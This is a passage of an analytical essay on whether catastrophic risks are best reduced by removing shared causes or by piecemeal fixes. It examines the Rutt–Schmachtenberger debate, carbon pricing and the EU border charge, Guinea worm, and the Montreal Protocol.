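There is strong evidence that AI speeds up the growth of technical capability, especially in software, where researchers have measured rapid gains in both attack and defence. The evidence that AI favours destruction is only moderate, because the most impressive attacks faced no active defenders and AI is also making software easier to secure. Breaking into a company's network falls far short of an existential catastrophe, and faster progress on benchmarks does not show how close anyone is to causing one.

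## Whether the causes must be removed or risks can be reduced one at a time

Even if most major risks share a few causes, removing those causes may not be the best way to reduce the danger. Guinea worm disease is an example. People catch it by drinking pond water that contains tiny crustaceans carrying the worm's larvae. About a year later, a worm emerges through the skin, and if the person wades into a pond to ease the pain, the worm releases new larvae there.

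Poverty contributes to Guinea worm disease, cholera, malnutrition and many other illnesses, so ending poverty would reduce them all. Health workers fought Guinea worm without waiting for poverty to end, by handing out cloth filters and teaching people with emerging worms to stay out of the water. There were about 3.5 million cases a year in the mid-1980s. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) reports 10 human cases in 2025, although many of the affected villages are still poor.

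Suppose five equal risks share a cause. Removing the cause would halve all five and cost 100, while halving each risk separately would cost 10 per risk, or 50 in total. But if the cause keeps producing new risks, people have to keep paying for fixes, and a second round of five would bring the total to 100. Schmachtenberger's case for removing the causes therefore depends on how quickly new risks appear and whether anyone can remove the causes.

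### The debate with Jim Rutt

On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt made the case for reform, adding that it might not be his own view. He argued that a government could restrain the market with about a dozen powerful settings instead of thousands of detailed rules. One was a carbon tax, backed by the matching tariff described earlier, that would start at $50 a ton and rise by $10 a year to $200 after 15 years. Another was a 200 per cent tax on advertising, which would triple the cost of an advertisement. He blamed advertising for inventing demand.

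Schmachtenberger, who had already called such reform "formally impossible", argued that donors and companies use their money to control lawmaking. Politicians need donors and allies, so a company facing a costly law can fund the law's opponents or threaten to move its headquarters and tax payments abroad. Limits on campaign spending would not easily solve this, because the politicians who win under the present rules would have to pass them, and donors can hide money in offshore accounts and think tanks.

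Rutt added an argument from the economist Mancur Olson that small groups with a lot at stake usually defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. If a law costs one company $100 million and gives 300 million people a benefit worth $1 each, the country gains overall, but only the company has much reason to hire lobbyists.

Canada's experience partly supports his other objection, that nations defect because voters turn against a carbon tax that rival countries lack. Worldwide carbon tax revenue fell by 20 per cent in 2025, largely because Canada abolished its fuel charge that April, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* (2026). But Canada kept its carbon price for large industrial plants, which are most exposed to foreign competition.

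To prove that reform is impossible, Schmachtenberger would have to show that every such law must fail. His reasons show only that powerful interests will resist. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon-pricing policies, covering just over 29 per cent of the world's emissions. The average price has doubled in a decade but is only about $21 a ton, less than half of Rutt's starting point. Governments evidently can pass these laws, but they mostly pass weak ones. Austria, one of the few countries that tax advertising, likewise charges only 5 per cent.

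### Europe's carbon border charge

The European Union now has something close to Rutt's tariff. Its manufacturers need permits for their emissions, but heavy industry has received many of these for free. As the EU withdraws the free permits, it is phasing in a matching charge on imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. The charge took effect in January 2026. Importers will start buying certificates for that year's goods in February 2027, according to *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (Silva, 2026).

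Suppose making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the European carbon price is €75 a tonne. Once the charge applies in full, the importer owes €150. If the steelmaker has already paid a carbon price of €25 a tonne at home, the importer owes €100. The total carbon cost is €150 either way, but in the second case the exporting country's government keeps €50 of it. Other governments therefore have a reason to price carbon themselves, which is the opposite of the defection Schmachtenberger predicted.

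Several countries have introduced carbon prices or are planning them. Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, reports that the European rules recognise carbon-pricing systems in China, India, Turkey, South Korea and Britain. India launched its system in 2026, and Britain plans its own border charge for 2027, according to Open Magazine's *UK CBAM Explained* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported in May that Brazil, one of the countries Schmachtenberger expected to defect, is also preparing a carbon price. The European border charge does not explain all of these systems, since China's national market opened in 2021, before the charge existed.

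His worry about leaks is better founded. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, calculates that the Chinese flat steel subject to the charge is only 0.8 per cent of China's flat steel production, so China could send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. At China's average emissions, the yearly charge on all its covered exports would be about €1.4 billion by 2034. If China sent only its cleanest goods, the charge would fall to about €300 million, and Chinese exporters would make a net gain because European prices are likely to rise. Their emissions in China might hardly change.

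The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) describes repeated objections from India and South Africa that Europe imposed the charge without their agreement. European governments have so far responded by strengthening it. On 1 December 2026 they reached a provisional deal with the European Parliament to cover 417 more products, made largely of steel or aluminium, starting in 2028, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). The deal also allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances", which lobbyists will probably try to widen.

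So far this reform looks difficult but possible. However, exporters can't easily ignore a market as large as the EU, and a smaller country would have much less influence.

### The institute's record of failures

The Civilization Research Institute's January 2025 paper *Reality Check* makes a broader case against piecemeal reform. It argues that no past strategy is an adequate precedent for preventing the catastrophes it expects, and that many apparent successes caused worse harm. Biofuels, for example, turned wild land into farms, and the American civil rights movement prompted the FBI to expand its surveillance.

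Some of the paper's claims are misleading or wrong. It says that about as many people live in extreme poverty today as in 1800. That is roughly true, but the world's population has grown about eightfold since then, so the share living in extreme poverty has fallen from around three-quarters to around a tenth.

The institute also says the world did not meaningfully achieve any of the UN's Millennium Development Goals by 2015. But one of the main targets was to halve the share of people in extreme poverty from its 1990 level, and by the UN's count, that share fell from 47 to 14 per cent in developing countries. Governments did miss other targets. For instance, deaths among young children fell by about half instead of the targeted two-thirds.

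Another claim is that the American chestnut, before a blight destroyed it, produced a hundred times more food calories than all of America's industrial farms do now. The US maize crop alone is about 380 million tonnes a year, or roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁵ kilocalories. To produce a hundred times that, about 4 billion chestnut trees would each have had to drop 17 tonnes of nuts a year, whereas a good orchard tree yields perhaps 50 kilograms.

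These errors do not refute the main argument, which depends more on how the institute chose its cases. The institute says it selected them to illustrate its assessment. It accepts that many charts show improvement but thinks none of them seriously counters its conclusion. Its main text leaves out smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the 20th century before a vaccination campaign stopped it in 1977. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War.

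The paper also rarely compares outcomes with what would have happened otherwise. If pollution rises from 100 to 120 after a new law but would have reached 150 without it, the law prevented more than half of the increase, even though it looks like a failure. The same comparison can also weaken the case that a policy succeeded. For example, much of the fall in extreme poverty came from China's economic growth, which began long before the UN adopted its goals in 2000.

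The institute does accept some successes, including the Guinea worm campaign, though it calls the disease eradicated slightly too early. The ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is a harder test because manufacturers profited from CFCs, whereas nobody profited from Guinea worm.

### The Montreal Protocol

CFCs are very stable, so they drift up to the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The thinner ozone layer then lets through more of the radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

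| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warn that CFCs could destroy ozone |
| 1985 | British scientists report a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica |
| 1987 | Countries sign the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve CFC use by the end of the century |
| 1990 | They agree to end it completely, and create a fund to help poorer countries |
| 1992 | They bring the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996 and add the first substitutes to the treaty |
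| 2010 | Poorer countries reach their own deadline for ending CFC use |
| 2016 | The Kigali Amendment extends the treaty to a later generation of substitutes |

The treaty discouraged defection by barring members from trading in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so a country that refused to join lost most of its suppliers and customers. The fund made joining affordable, and every country eventually ratified the treaty.

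Countries have now phased out about 99 per cent of the main ozone-destroying gases. NASA scientists calculated in 2009 that without the ban, two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. A UN-backed scientific panel projected in 2022 that ozone would instead return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

Some producers cheated. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions had dropped sharply by 2019. Schmachtenberger is right that cheats can hide in a large system, but in this case air samples revealed the cheating.

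According to the institute, DuPont agreed to the transition only once it held patents on substitutes. Substitutes did matter, but the threat of a ban helped to create them. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986, when it seemed likely. In March 1988, six months after countries signed the treaty, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its main new refrigerant reached the market only in the early 1990s.

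The institute is also right that the first substitutes, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), still damaged ozone, and that the next ones, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), warm the climate. Its claim that HFCs are even worse for the climate is true only in some comparisons. Some HFC blends cause about twice as much warming as the HCFC they replaced, but the most common HFC causes only about an eighth as much, tonne for tonne, as the CFC that refrigerators used before the ban.

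Countries have agreed under the Kigali Amendment to cut HFCs by 80 per cent or more over the coming decades. Scientists expect this to avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100. The institute's main text does not mention the amendment. This omission matters because the amendment shows governments correcting the side effect of an earlier solution.

The ozone treaty is still a limited precedent. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont earned only a small part of its revenue from them. Fossil fuels are the main business of many companies and some countries, which will fight restrictions much harder.

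### Too little time for either approach

Replacing rivalry would first require a blueprint, and Schmachtenberger conceded to Rutt that nobody has produced one. He knew of no model that would work while private property remained. He imagined a fairly small group starting a society with shared resources and no reward for hiding information. Because its members could trust one another, they would solve problems faster, and outsiders would copy them.

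Schmachtenberger thought rivals would leave such a society alone because it would threaten nobody and export useful solutions. That is hard to reconcile with his own account of history, in which warlike cultures slaughtered peaceful ones. He also argued that nobody could turn better cooperation into a weapon, but people who cooperate unusually well could raise a strong army. Rutt said he and others had worked on a similar project, Game B, which failed because they found no convincing route from the present system to the new one.

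The institute concedes that there is no "detailed and executable plan" for the whole metacrisis and doubts that one could exist. A lack of precedents is at least as strong an argument against rebuilding civilisation as it is against reform.

Rebuilding would also take time. At a constant existential risk of 0.2 per cent a year, as in the earlier survival calculation, the chance of catastrophe during a 100-year project would be 18 per cent. Fixes that immediately halved the annual risk would reduce that to about 10 per cent. Even someone who accepts Schmachtenberger's whole diagnosis should therefore want many of the piecemeal fixes. If AI surpasses people at nearly everything within a few years, there will be time only for piecemeal fixes, and perhaps too little even for new AI laws to take effect.

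But a fix for one danger may do nothing about the next. The ban on CFCs did not make an engineered pandemic less likely, and the nuclear treaties did not stop the race to build AI. Fixes are more useful when they leave behind something people can use again, such as inspectors, a fund or a habit of negotiating. Governments used the ozone treaty's institutions again to restrict HFCs, for example. But the Kigali Amendment, which set those restrictions, came 29 years after the first agreement, and AI companies now release new models every few months.
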